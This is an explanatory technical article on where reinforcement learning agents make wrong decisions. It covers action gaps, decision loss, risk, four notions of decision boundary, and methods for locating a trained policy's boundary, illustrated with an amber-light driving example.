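# Where reinforcement learning agents make mistakes: finding high-risk states and testing whether they lie near decision boundaries

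## What counts as a wrong decision, a risky state and a decision boundary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Researchers have trained agents to play video games, hold a simulated helicopter in a hover and regulate the flow out of a chemical tank. A trained agent may do well on average and still act badly in a small share of situations, and anyone who tests or supervises it would like to know which ones. A natural guess is that mistakes gather where the best action changes, say from braking to driving on. Researchers define mistakes, their severity and decision boundaries in more than one way, so testing this guess requires choosing definitions first.

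### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state *s*, which holds everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write the total that the agent tries to make as large as possible, the return, as

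$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, $a = \pi(s)$. In most current agents the rule is a neural network. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following π from then on:

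$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_1) \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right]$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s_1)$ is the expected return from the next state under π. An optimal policy π* takes the action with the highest optimal value, $Q^*(s,a)$, in every state.

How much hangs on the choice in a given state? The usual measure is the action gap, which Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, define as the difference in value between the best action and the second-best one:

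$$\Delta(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a \neq \pi^*(s)} Q^*(s,a)$$

(Some writers call the same quantity the margin, among them Pokou (2026), in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*.)

Suppose a traffic light turns amber when a driving agent's car is *d* metres from the stop line, and the agent can either stop or go. If *d* is less than 20, going is better because stopping would take very hard braking. If *d* is greater than 20, stopping is better.

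In case A the junction is empty and a wrong choice brings only a small penalty. This penalty equals the action gap, 0.1 × |d − 20|, so it is 0.1 at 21 metres and 2 at 40 metres. Case B is the same except that there is cross traffic, and going from beyond 20 metres also causes a collision with a penalty of 10. The total penalty for a wrong choice is still 0.1 at 19 metres, but it rises to about 10 at 21 metres.

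In both case A and case B, a car at 21 metres is one metre from the point where the best action switches, but the action gaps of the two states are very different. Pokou measures closeness in value and counts a state as near the boundary if its action gap is at most some small number ε. With ε = 0.5, the near states run from 15 to 25 metres in case A but only from 15 to 20 metres in case B, so the car at 21 metres is near the boundary only in case A.

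### Wrong decisions, losses and failures

The agent does not have the true values, only what it learned in training. An agent that uses estimated action values switches actions where its estimates cross, which may not be where the true values cross. Suppose this agent goes at any distance up to 22 metres and stops beyond that.

Between 20 and 22 metres it then makes a wrong decision, meaning that its action differs from the best one. The decision loss is the value which that decision gives up:

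$$\ell_{\pi}(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))$$

At 21 metres the loss is 0.1 in case A and about 10 in case B. The agent is wrong at the same distances in both cases, so counting its errors would not distinguish a nuisance from a crash. With only two actions, the loss from a wrong decision equals the action gap. With a third action, such as swerving onto the pavement, the gap is only the smallest loss a wrong decision can cause, because the agent might pick something much worse than the second-best action.

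Counting errors and pricing them can also put methods in a different order. Pokou trained several classifiers to reproduce the exact optimal policy in stock-ordering problems. The classifier with the fewest wrong decisions erred in 0.83 per cent of states, but a different one gave up the least value. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, warn that training on a plain count, which treats every mistake alike, can produce surprisingly bad policies. They weight each mistake by its action gap instead. (They also argue that a small gap makes the two actions easier to confuse and the confusion cheaper.)

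At exactly 20 metres in case A, stopping and going are worth the same, so neither is wrong. Pokou uses a fixed rule to name one of the tied actions as optimal. This does not harm the policy, but a count of disagreements would include the other action as an error even though its loss is zero.

Judging a decision wrong requires an oracle, a source of the right answer. Pokou's problems are small enough that a computer can provide this answer by solving them exactly. In larger tasks, a stronger agent or a human expert has to serve as the oracle, and either will make some errors.

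The action gap measures the loss from a single mistake, even if the agent would repeat it. Bellemare and colleagues show this with an agent that has an endless supply of cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently into a bad state. Abstaining gives no reward. They set the numbers so that an agent that eats once and then always abstains loses ε, which is the action gap. But an agent with a wrong estimate of the cake's value will eat every time, and its loss is ε/(1 − γ/2), or nearly 2ε when γ is close to 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) criticizes the action gap for the same reason and proposes a "policy gap" instead, the smallest difference in value at a state between the policy in question and any other policy that acts differently there. For the driving agent, the gap at 21 metres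 is the loss from one bad crossing, but if the agent meets a similar light every day, it incurs that loss every day.

A failure, by contrast, is an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) that reaches an unsafe state or does not complete the task, regardless of which decision caused it. In case A the agent errs at 21 metres and no failure follows, but in case B the same error ends in a crash.

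The older literature ties the word "risk" to failure rather than to error. Geibel introduced the definition in 2001, and Geibel and Wysotzki develop it for processes with error states, such as a chemical plant whose temperature or pressure has passed the point where it may explode. The risk of a state under a policy is the probability that the agent, following that policy from there, ends up in the set Φ of error states:

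$$\rho^{\pi}(s) = P(\,s_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid s_0 = s\,)$$

Risk is itself a kind of value. If the agent receives a signal of 1 for ending in an error state and 0 otherwise, the risk is the expected total of that signal, without discounting. The agent can therefore learn risk much as it learns action values.

Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to maximise the return while keeping the risk below a threshold that the user sets. If the agent instead maximised the return with a large penalty on error states, they argue, it would generally avoid those states, but nobody would know how likely it still was to enter one. They also distinguish their risk from the spread of the return, which is what "risk" means in much of finance. In their experience, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as it can does not necessarily have a more variable return than one that heads for the goal.

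Under this definition, a state can be very risky even if the agent makes no wrong decision there. If the car is on sheet ice 10 metres from the line and a lorry is stalled across the junction, the car will crash whether it tries to stop or keeps going. The risk is 1 under every policy and, if the two collisions are penalised equally, the action gap is zero, so neither choice is wrong. The agent may have made its mistake several seconds earlier by approaching too fast, or it may have made none because the ice was invisible. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) calls a state "bad" if every policy leads from it to an unsafe state with certainty. Some other papers call such states dead ends. Tappler and colleagues see little point in testing an agent there, since it is bound to fail.

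In case B, with the car at 21 metres, our agent goes, so its risk is also 1, but a policy that stopped would have a risk of zero. To tell the two states apart, we need the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from each one. Most real cases fall between these two. If one stop in fifty on a wet road ends in a skid and a crash, stopping from 40 metres carries a risk of 0.02 even though it is the right thing to do.

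*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of how researchers use the word "risk", makes much the same distinction. It uses "policy risk" for cases where a better action was available than one the policy takes, and "domain risk" for transitions that someone outside the agent has marked as bad. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use risk in a third, unrelated sense, to mean unfamiliarity. They give a state a risk of 1 if it lies further than a set distance from every example in the agent's memory, and 0 otherwise. If the memory holds only lights between 5 and 60 metres away, a state with the light 80 metres away would get a risk of 1, even though stopping from there is easy.

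### Four things that go by the name of boundary

Researchers use the terms "decision boundary", "boundary state" and "failure boundary" for at least four different sets. The table shows where each set lies in the amber-light example, for the agent that switches at 22 metres.

| Boundary | What it consists of | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy boundary | States at which the trained agent's chosen action changes | 22 m | 22 m |
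| Indifference boundary | States at which the two best actions have equal true value | 20 m | 20 m |
| Safety boundary | States from which failure is still avoidable, but some action can make it unavoidable | none | every distance beyond 20 m |
| Pass/fail boundary | The line between starting conditions in which the agent succeeds and those in which it fails | none | 20 m and 22 m |

The policy boundary depends only on the agent, so it can be found without knowing which actions are right. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds it by changing the features of a state in the smallest possible steps until the agent's action changes. Its distance measure adds up the changes in the numerical features and counts 1 for each categorical feature that changes. The user chooses the features, and this choice affects the distance. A car at 21 metres is one unit from the point where the agent's action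 changes if its position is recorded in metres, but only a fifth of a unit away if it is recorded in car lengths of five metres. A state near the policy boundary can still be one where the agent acts correctly, as it does when it stops at 22.5 metres.

The indifference boundary depends on the task and is the same for every agent trained on it. In the example, the wrong decisions fill exactly the strip between it and the policy boundary. Pokou adds that the best action can switch only at a tie if the action values change continuously from state to state. In case B they do not, because the value of going drops by 10 just past 20 metres. There is a tie at exactly 20 metres only because the example has the collision happen beyond that distance. If the collision happened from 20 metres onwards, the best action would still switch, but the two actions would not be worth the same at any distance.

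For the safety boundary, Tappler and colleagues use the term "boundary states", meaning states that are not yet bad but in which at least one action can lead to a bad state. They look for such states in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* and start the agent near them to see whether it escapes. Boundary states can cover a wide region. In case B, a car at 40 metres is a boundary state because going would end in a collision. It is also 20 metres away from the indifference boundary, so an agent would choose to go only if it badly misjudged the value of going.

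The pass/fail boundary separates starting conditions under which a run passes from those under which it fails. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study robots that handle objects. They vary the position, orientation or size of something in the scene and identify pairs of neighbouring settings between which the same policy's success rate drops. In the driving example, the agent in case B fails from just beyond 20 metres up to 22 metres and passes everywhere else, so the failing strip has two edges. The agent changes its action at 22 metres, but at 20 metres its action stays the same and the consequences change. A search for changes in the agent's action would therefore find only the edge at 22 metres.

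Failing regions can also take shapes other than neat strips. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) maps passing and failing test cases, with up to 100,000 generated for each agent. Many failures formed blocks, and agents trained with different algorithms had the same kind of blocks in the same environment. Other failures were isolated points scattered among the passes.

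A recent definition falls between the safety boundary and the pass/fail boundary. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) study robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They define the recoverability of a state as the probability that the policy being tested still succeeds within the remaining steps, and place the "failure boundary" where that probability falls to a chosen threshold. To find it in 192 failed runs, they restarted the simulator 16 to 32 times from each state they probed and looked for the step at which the estimated chance of success dropped below one half. Unlike the safety boundary, which takes account of everything any policy could do, the failure boundary moves if the policy improves. At 21 metres in case B, our agent has no chance of success, so it is already past the failure boundary. The state is still a boundary state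 under Tappler and colleagues' definition, because the car could stop.

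## Why would mistakes gather near a boundary, and what do they cost there?

An agent that learns action values takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its estimates are never exact, but an error matters only if it changes which action has the highest estimate. If stopping is worth 4 more than going, the agent can misjudge both values by 1 and still stop. If stopping is worth only 0.1 more, a much smaller error can make it go. This is why one might guess that mistakes gather near a boundary, and a version of that guess has a short proof for agents of this kind.

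### Where a value-based agent can go wrong

Suppose that every estimated action value $\hat Q(s,a)$ lies within ε of the true value $Q^*(s,a)$. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest estimate, which the agent takes, and $a^*$ the best action. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,\hat a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat Q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred $\hat a$ to $a^*$. So the agent loses at most 2ε in one decision. A wrong action loses at least the action gap, which is the loss from taking the second-best action, so the agent can be wrong only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) proved this for two actions, and Kolomeytsev's *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) proves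 both bounds for any finite number of actions.

In case A of the amber-light example, where the junction is empty, the gap grows by 0.1 with each metre from the 20-metre mark. If ε is 0.1, mistakes are possible only between 18 and 22 metres. In case B, with cross traffic, the gap jumps to about 10 just past 20 metres, so value errors of 0.1 can't make the agent go at 21 metres. If it does go there, its estimate of at least one of the two values must be off by about 5 or more.

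The result is about the gap, though, and a small gap does not always mean that the best action changes nearby. On an empty motorway, the left lane might have a value 0.05 higher than the middle lane for ten kilometres. Small value errors could put the agent in the wrong lane anywhere along that stretch, far from any point where the best lane changes.

The gap between the best and second-best actions is also useful only when the agent chooses from a short list of actions. If it sets a steering angle instead, there is no second-best action, since an angle a hundredth of a degree off is worth almost the same as the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) replaces the gap with a measure of how fast the value falls away from its peak. An action at distance *d* from the best one loses at least about $g(s)\,d^p$, where *p* is a fixed power. The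 hard states are those with a small *g(s)*, where the value is so flat around its peak that the best action is hard to tell from its neighbours.

### How single losses add up over a run

A bound on one decision does not yet give the cost of a policy that makes many. Pokou proves an exact formula for the total. Starting from state $s_0$, a policy π falls short of the optimal value by

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell_\pi(s_0) + \gamma\,\ell_\pi(s_1) + \gamma^2\,\ell_\pi(s_2) + \dots\right]$$

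where $\ell_\pi(s)$ is the decision loss. The proof goes one step at a time. The first decision gives up $\ell_\pi(s_0)$ and takes the agent to $s_1$, where the policy again falls short of the optimum by some amount, now discounted by γ. Splitting that amount in the same way, over and over, gives the sum. Averaged over starting states, the formula becomes

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\left[\ell_\pi(s)\right]$$

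Here $J$ is a policy's expected return and $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the agent visits, with later visits weighted less. With γ = 0.95, the factor in front is 20. Suppose a tenth of these visits fall between 20 and 22 metres in case A, and the agent wrongly goes at those distances but makes no other mistakes. The average loss in that strip is 0.1, so the average over all visits is 0.01 and the total loss is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

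The formula also accounts for the cake example. The agent that always eats loses ε each time and has an even chance of facing the same choice again. The expected discounted number of such choices is 1/(1 − γ/2), so the total loss is ε/(1 − γ/2), which matches what Bellemare and colleagues calculated.

This method attributes a loss to the decision that caused it, even if the consequences come much later. If the car on sheet ice got there by driving too fast, the method attributes the loss to the moment when the car failed to slow down. A search for decisions that cause large losses can therefore find a different state from a search for crashes.

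The formula also weights states by how often the agent visits them, and the agent's mistakes affect where it goes next. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) shows how this can matter for learned provers, programs that build formal proofs step by step while a checker verifies each step. If the prover's value estimates are off by at most ε, its chance of finishing a proof within its budget falls short of the best possible chance by at most 2ε times the average number of steps it takes. The bound has to use the learned prover's steps rather than an ideal prover's, because one early mistake can lead to a dead end or a much longer proof.

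### How often does the agent meet a close call?

The total loss depends on how much of its time the agent spends in states with small gaps. Theorists usually describe this with a margin condition, borrowed from the study of classifiers:

$$P_{s \sim d^\pi}\left(\Delta(s) \le \varepsilon\right) \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon^{\alpha}$$

This means the share of visits to states with a gap of at most ε shrinks at least as fast as ε to the power α. Suppose the car in case A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60 metres from the line when the light changes. The gap is at most ε within 10ε metres on either side of the boundary, so the share is 20ε/60, or ε/3 (for ε up to 2). C is therefore 1/3 and α is 1. If the gap instead grew with the square of the distance from the boundary, small gaps would be more common and α would be only 1/2. If every gap were at least some fixed positive amount, α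 could be arbitrarily large.

With two actions, as noted earlier, a wrong decision costs exactly the gap:

$$\ell_\pi(s) = \Delta(s)\;\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s) \ne \pi^*(s)\}$$

Now suppose that the agent errs only where the gap is at most ε. Each mistake then costs at most ε, and such states make up at most $C\varepsilon^\alpha$ of its visits. Putting these into the formula for the total gives Pokou's bound for two actions:

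$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\;\varepsilon^{\alpha+1}$$

With α = 1, halving ε cuts the bound to a quarter, because the mistakes become both rarer and cheaper.

With three or more actions, a mistake can lose much more value than the gap. Pokou's general bound allows for this and shrinks only as $\varepsilon^\alpha$, with a constant that contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 400 at γ = 0.95. But if an agent's value estimates are all within ε of the true values, it cannot lose more than 2ε, whichever wrong action it picks.

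These theorems assume that the policy is right wherever the gap exceeds ε, and derive the loss from that assumption. They therefore don't explain why errors concentrate near indifference boundaries, although Pokou's abstract presents the loss decomposition as an explanation. For an agent with accurate action values, the 2ε result justifies the assumption. Pokou's own classifiers learn from examples labelled with the best action and don't estimate values, so only measurement can show whether their errors lie near the boundary.

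His theory also doesn't settle which states training should focus on. Pokou's "margin-aware" classifier weights each training example by 1/(Δ + η), where Δ is the gap and η is a small constant, so examples next to the boundary count most. Farahmand and colleagues instead weight mistakes by the gap. If η is negligible, a state with a gap of 0.1 gets 40 times the weight of a state with a gap of 4 under the first scheme, and one-fortieth of its weight under the second. An engineer who wants few mistakes has reason to prefer the first scheme, and one who wants mistakes that lose little value the second.

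Farahmand introduced the margin condition to reinforcement learning, under the name "action-gap regularity", to explain why practitioners often saw agents perform almost perfectly while their value estimates were still far off. He illustrates it with a chain of 500 states and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.95, in which a computer improves its value estimates in rounds. After *k* rounds, the largest value error has shrunk roughly in proportion to $\gamma^k$, and the loss of the resulting policy roughly in proportion to $\gamma^{1.85k}$. At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the value error to about 8 per cent of its initial size and the loss to under 1 per cent.

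Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the same speed-up in learning from recorded data. They built a small artificial problem with two actions and ran a standard algorithm on between 64 and 512 recorded transitions, 70 times at each size. Existing theory gave an upper bound on the loss proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* transitions, but the measured loss fell at about the rate $1/n$ (the fitted exponent was −0.96 ± 0.08). They explain the difference by arguing that the value errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and that, when α = 1, the loss shrinks as the square of those errors.

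They argue that we should generally expect α = 1 when states are continuous, because the difference between two action values normally crosses zero at a boundary without flattening out first. With finitely many states, there is always a smallest positive gap between action values, and the loss vanishes exponentially fast once the errors are well below that gap. The gap may be tiny, so this fast decline may start late.

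The condition's usefulness also depends on which policy's visits it covers. Farahmand measures gaps over the states that an optimal policy visits, and multiplies the bound by a coefficient for how much more often other policies reach those states. If the agent can reach states that the optimal policy never visits, this coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. Hu and colleagues instead require the condition to hold for every policy the learner might end up with. A driving agent that approaches junctions too fast will meet situations that a careful driver never sees, so a limit on the careful driver's close decisions doesn't limit how many the fast agent faces.

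### Why the costliest states lie a little off the boundary

The 2ε result puts mistakes inside a zone but does not tell how they spread within it. For that, suppose there are two actions with true gap *g*, and that the agent's estimate of the gap equals *g* plus a random error. Let the error follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The agent picks the wrong action when the error outweighs the gap, so

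$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi(-g/\sigma), \qquad \text{expected loss} = g\,\Phi(-g/\sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table turns gaps into metres for case A with σ = 0.5.

| True gap | Chance of a wrong action | Expected loss | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 m |
| 0.75σ | 0.23 | 0.17σ | 3.75 m |
| 2σ | 0.023 | 0.046σ | 10 m |
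| 3σ | 0.0013 | 0.004σ | 15 m |

(At a gap of exactly zero neither action is wrong, so the 0.50 is the value that the chance approaches as the gap shrinks.)

Mistakes are most frequent at the boundary, but they cause no loss there. The expected loss peaks at a gap of about 0.75σ. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) likewise note in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that noise harms the policy only where the gap is about as large as the noise. If the agent meets all sizes of gap equally often, states with gaps larger than σ produce about a fifth of the mistakes and nearly half of the loss. Under the same assumption, the total loss is proportional to σ², which is the squared rate that Hu and colleagues derive.

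In case B, the same noise puts almost all the agent's mistakes on the near side of the boundary, where it brakes for a light it should have driven through. Every gap beyond 20 metres is more than 20σ, so the agent practically never goes when it should stop. Most of its mistakes do little harm, and a map of them would show only one edge of the boundary.

All of this assumes that the errors in learned values average out to zero, but often they don't. When an agent takes the highest of several noisy estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. Standard training then uses this inflated number to update the values of earlier states. Fox and colleagues warn that the bias can spread from state to state until an action with a large gap looks best because it leads to states whose values are badly inflated.

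A bias can do far more damage than noise of the same size. If the estimated gap is off by 2σ in favour of the wrong action, an agent facing a true gap of 2σ chooses wrongly half the time. Its expected loss is then σ, about 22 times the figure in the table.

### Can training widen the gap?

If small gaps make mistakes more likely, one remedy is to widen the gaps in the learned values. Training normally moves the estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Bellemare and colleagues alter this rule, called the Bellman operator. In their "consistent" version, if an action leaves the agent in the same state, the update uses the value of taking that action again instead of the value of the best next action.

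For the cake-eating agent, this widens the gap from ε to the full loss from eating every time, so only a correspondingly larger error would make the agent eat. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the new rule leaves the best action unchanged.

They tried it on a simulated bicycle that the agent has to balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away. Each decision lasts a hundredth of a second and a successful ride takes at least 50,000 of them, so no single decision matters much. Their table of values was also coarse, with ten grid points for each of six measurements. In the early rounds, policies trained with the ordinary rule rode in circles forever, while those trained with the consistent rule soon reached the goal.

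An older method, advantage learning, widens gaps in every state. It uses the ordinary update and then subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \hat Q_{\text{ordinary}}(s,a) - \alpha'\left(\max_b \hat Q(s,b) - \hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

Each action's learned value drops by a fraction α′ of its gap below the highest learned value. (This α′ is different from the α in the margin condition.) In the long run, this multiplies the gaps by 1/(1 − α′), so α′ = 0.9 makes them ten times as wide. Only the learned values change, so a wrong decision still loses as much reward as before. Wider gaps make mistakes rarer only if the estimation errors do not grow along with them.

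The penalty can also do harm, because it falls on whichever action currently looks worse, and early in training that may be the best one. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (Zhang, Gan and Tan, 2022) shows this with a chain of eleven states, numbered 0 to 10 from the left. The agent tries to move left or right and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. States on the right give a reward of 1 and states on the left give −1, except the leftmost, which gives 3. Moving left is best everywhere, but after ten rounds of updates the agent still moves right in states 4 to 10 because of the immediate rewards there.

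The ordinary rule found the optimal policy after 78 rounds and advantage learning after 138. A modified version, which adds the penalty only when an action's value is close to the highest, took 113. The average gap at the end was 1.65 with the ordinary rule, about 163 with advantage learning and about 16 with the modified version. Estimating a decision's stakes from the learned gaps would therefore give very different results for these three agents, even though they all act optimally.

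*Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (2017) reports a similar slowdown. Gaps were largest as α′ approached 1, but at exactly 1 learning was slow because the best action stayed undervalued for a long time. Setting α′ to 0.8 did better.

*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) casts doubt on the idea that small gaps are harmful in themselves. Its experiments did not support small gaps as the reason agents trained with a low discount factor tend to perform poorly, whether the gaps were measured in absolute terms or relative to the size of the values. The researchers propose instead that performance suffers because the gaps differ greatly in size from one state to another. This fits the 2ε result reasonably well. If all the gaps shrink together, the errors may shrink with them, but if one network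 has to represent gaps of 10 and gaps of 0.001, an error that is harmless in the first kind of state can determine which action the agent picks in the second.

### Displaced boundaries and islands

The argument so far holds only if the value errors are small in every state that matters, which isn't guaranteed for a trained neural network. Most analyses of learned values bound only the average error. An average of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.01 in every state, or zero in 99 per cent of states and 1 in the rest. In the second case, the agent might err in those bad states wherever they lie, at gaps of up to 2.

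Farahmand also derives a weaker bound from average error. When the exponent of the margin condition is 1, the loss shrinks as the square of the largest error, but only as the 4/3 power of the root-mean-square error. Hu and colleagues need large errors to be very unlikely at each state and action taken separately, rather than a strict limit on every error. They prove that this holds only for values that are linear in known features, given data that cover those features well. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* also depends on conditions on coverage and margins, which it describes as modelling assumptions. More training may not help. Kolomeytsev constructs a case in which a persistent error in the scores used to choose actions keeps the loss above zero.

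It is still true of each state separately that if the agent errs there, at least one of its value estimates is off by at least half the gap. So where the agent makes mistakes depends on where the value errors are large as well as on where the gaps are small. Two driving agents in case A show the difference.

One of them overestimates the value of going by 0.3 at every distance, so it switches from going to stopping at 23 metres instead of 20. The other switches correctly at 20 metres, but between 60 and 65 metres it goes when it should stop, perhaps because it rarely encountered a light at that distance in training. States where it acts correctly separate these mistakes from the true boundary.

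| | Switches at 23 m | Island at 60 to 65 m |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per mistake | 0.15 | 4.25 |
| Furthest mistake from the indifference boundary | 3 m | 45 m |
| Furthest mistake from the agent's own policy boundary | 3 m | 2.5 m |

If all distances are equally common, the agent loses about 47 times as much value from the island as from the displaced boundary. To produce the island, it must misjudge at least one value by 2 or more. An error limit that held everywhere would therefore have to be at least 2, which would permit mistakes at any distance from 0 to 65 metres. The 2ε result would still be true, but it would not help locate the mistakes.

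Some kinds of policy cannot have islands. With one measurement and two actions, a linear classifier has a single switching point, which may be misplaced but cannot enclose a separate region. Pokou notes that a neural network can represent disconnected regions.

The last row of the table complicates any test of whether mistakes lie near boundaries. The island agent's mistakes are all at least 40 metres from the point where the best action changes, but within 2.5 metres of a point where the agent's own action changes. The second distance has to be small because the island itself creates two new pieces of policy boundary, at 60 and 65 metres.

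Either the agent's action or the best action must change somewhere on the line from a state where the agent is wrong to the nearest state where it is right. Every mistake is therefore at least as close to a policy or indifference boundary as it is to the nearest correct decision. If mistakes are rare and scattered, each has correct decisions close by in every direction, so mistakes lie near a boundary almost by construction. In the eleven-state chain, for example, moving left is always best, so there is no indifference boundary, but an agent that moves right in states 4 to 10 still has a policy boundary between states 3 and 4.

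The closeness of mistakes to the policy boundary is informative only when compared with that of correct decisions. The island agent acts correctly in all the states from 57.5 to 60 metres, which are as close to its policy boundary as its mistakes are. Closeness to the indifference boundary would distinguish the two agents immediately, but measuring it requires an oracle that can identify where the best action changes.

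## How can the boundary of a trained policy be found, and the distance to it measured?

The policy boundary depends only on the agent, so a tester can look for it without an oracle. The tester gives the agent two slightly different states and checks whether its action changes. If the agent chooses actions at random, the tester can compare the most probable action in each state. There are usually far too many states to try them all, so practical methods rely either on assumptions about the policy's shape or on access to the agent's network.

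### Counting and bisecting

If the states form a small grid, the tester can simply query them all. In his stock-ordering and queueing problems, Pokou links each state to its immediate neighbours and calls each link an edge. The boundary is the set of edges whose two states have different actions, and its normalized length is

$$L = \frac{\text{number of edges with different actions at their ends}}{\text{number of all edges}}$$

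He defines *L* for exact optimal policies, but it can be counted the same way for a trained agent. His stock-ordering grid is 33 states by 25, with 1,592 edges. A straight boundary across the shorter side would cut 25 of those edges, so *L* would be 1.6 per cent. If two actions alternated like the squares of a checkerboard, *L* would be 100 per cent. Halving the grid spacing would roughly halve the 1.6 per cent without changing the policy, so *L* can only compare policies on the same grid.

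Pokou also counts the connected regions in which the action stays the same. This count would reveal the island described earlier. The driving agent that switches at 23 metres has two regions, while the one that also goes between 60 and 65 metres has four. An engineer who expected a single switching point could tell from the count alone that something was wrong.

The cost is one query per state, which becomes hopeless quickly. Ten measurements with 25 values each make about 95 trillion states.

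In a continuous state space, the tester can instead use bisection, starting with two states where the policy chooses different actions. The tester queries the policy at the midpoint, keeps a half whose endpoints still have different actions, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024. If a driving agent goes at 10 metres from the line and stops at 50, ten queries narrow the 40-metre interval to about 4 centimetres.

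Bisection finds one switching point but doesn't show whether there are others. For the island agent, a search between 10 and 70 metres starts at 40, where the agent stops, and then closes in on 20 metres without ever testing a distance inside the island. The midpoints must also be meaningful states. This holds for distances, but averaging two camera images produces a double exposure.

### Sampling near the boundary

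Tracing a whole boundary requires repeating the bisection at many places along it. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) tests this on artificial policies defined on a 2 × 2 square. In the basic set-up, smooth boundaries that never cross separate four actions.

One procedure queried random states. The other, active sampling, used early results to estimate where the action changes, concentrated its queries there, and then located each boundary point with up to 22 bisections. Both had access only to the policy's actions. Pokou measured the boundary error as the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either the true or the estimated boundary to the nearest point on the other. He also rebuilt the policy from the estimated boundary and compared it with the original at 100,000 new states. The table gives averages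 over 30 repetitions and five families of smooth policies.

| Query budget | Boundary error, active | Boundary error, random | Disagreement, active | Disagreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.417 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.219 | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.024 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.00006 | 0.015 | 0.004% | 0.8% |

The budgets are nominal, so they only roughly indicate how many queries were used. Elsewhere, Pokou reports about 22,000 actual queries for active runs with the same disagreement as in the last row.

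The gain depends on the boundary being regular. When Pokou ran the same procedure on fragmented policies, such as checkerboards and random labels, with about as many queries, the rebuilt policy disagreed with the original in 18.6 per cent of states. None of the policies he tested came from training, and a trained network can have isolated regions where its action differs from the one around them. A tester who doesn't know how regular the boundary is should therefore reserve some queries to check the finished map at random states.

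Bisection also needs many more queries as dimensions are added. Pokou describes each boundary by 240 points and uses 22 bisection steps for each point, which makes 5,280 queries. With a third measurement, the boundary becomes a surface, and describing it at the same resolution takes 57,600 points and about 1.3 million queries. Each further measurement multiplies these numbers by 240. Pokou argues that the number of queries depends on the complexity of the boundary and not on the number of states, but a boundary in more dimensions usually takes more points to describe.

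### The region around a single decision

If the tester cares about only one decision, perhaps because the agent has just done something odd, it is enough to map the states near that decision. Elashkin and Grumberg do this with STACHE, using the distance introduced earlier, which adds up the changes in a state's features.

The search begins by querying the agent's action in every state one unit away from the starting state. If the action is the same as in the starting state, the search adds the state to the region and goes on to that state's neighbours. If the action differs, it records the state and goes no further in that direction. The search finds the connected region in which the action stays the same and the states just outside it. The recorded states closest to the starting state differ from it by the smallest change that alters the decision, and Elashkin and Grumberg call them minimal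 counterfactuals.

One test of the method used an agent that has to reach a goal square in an empty room in the MiniGrid environment. In one state the agent moves forward, and the region contains 16 states. In another it also moves forward, but the region contains only 2, so almost any change of position or direction makes the agent turn instead.

In both states, however, shifting the agent by one cell is enough to change its action. Both are therefore at distance 1 from the boundary, and only the size of the region distinguishes the stable decision from the fragile one.

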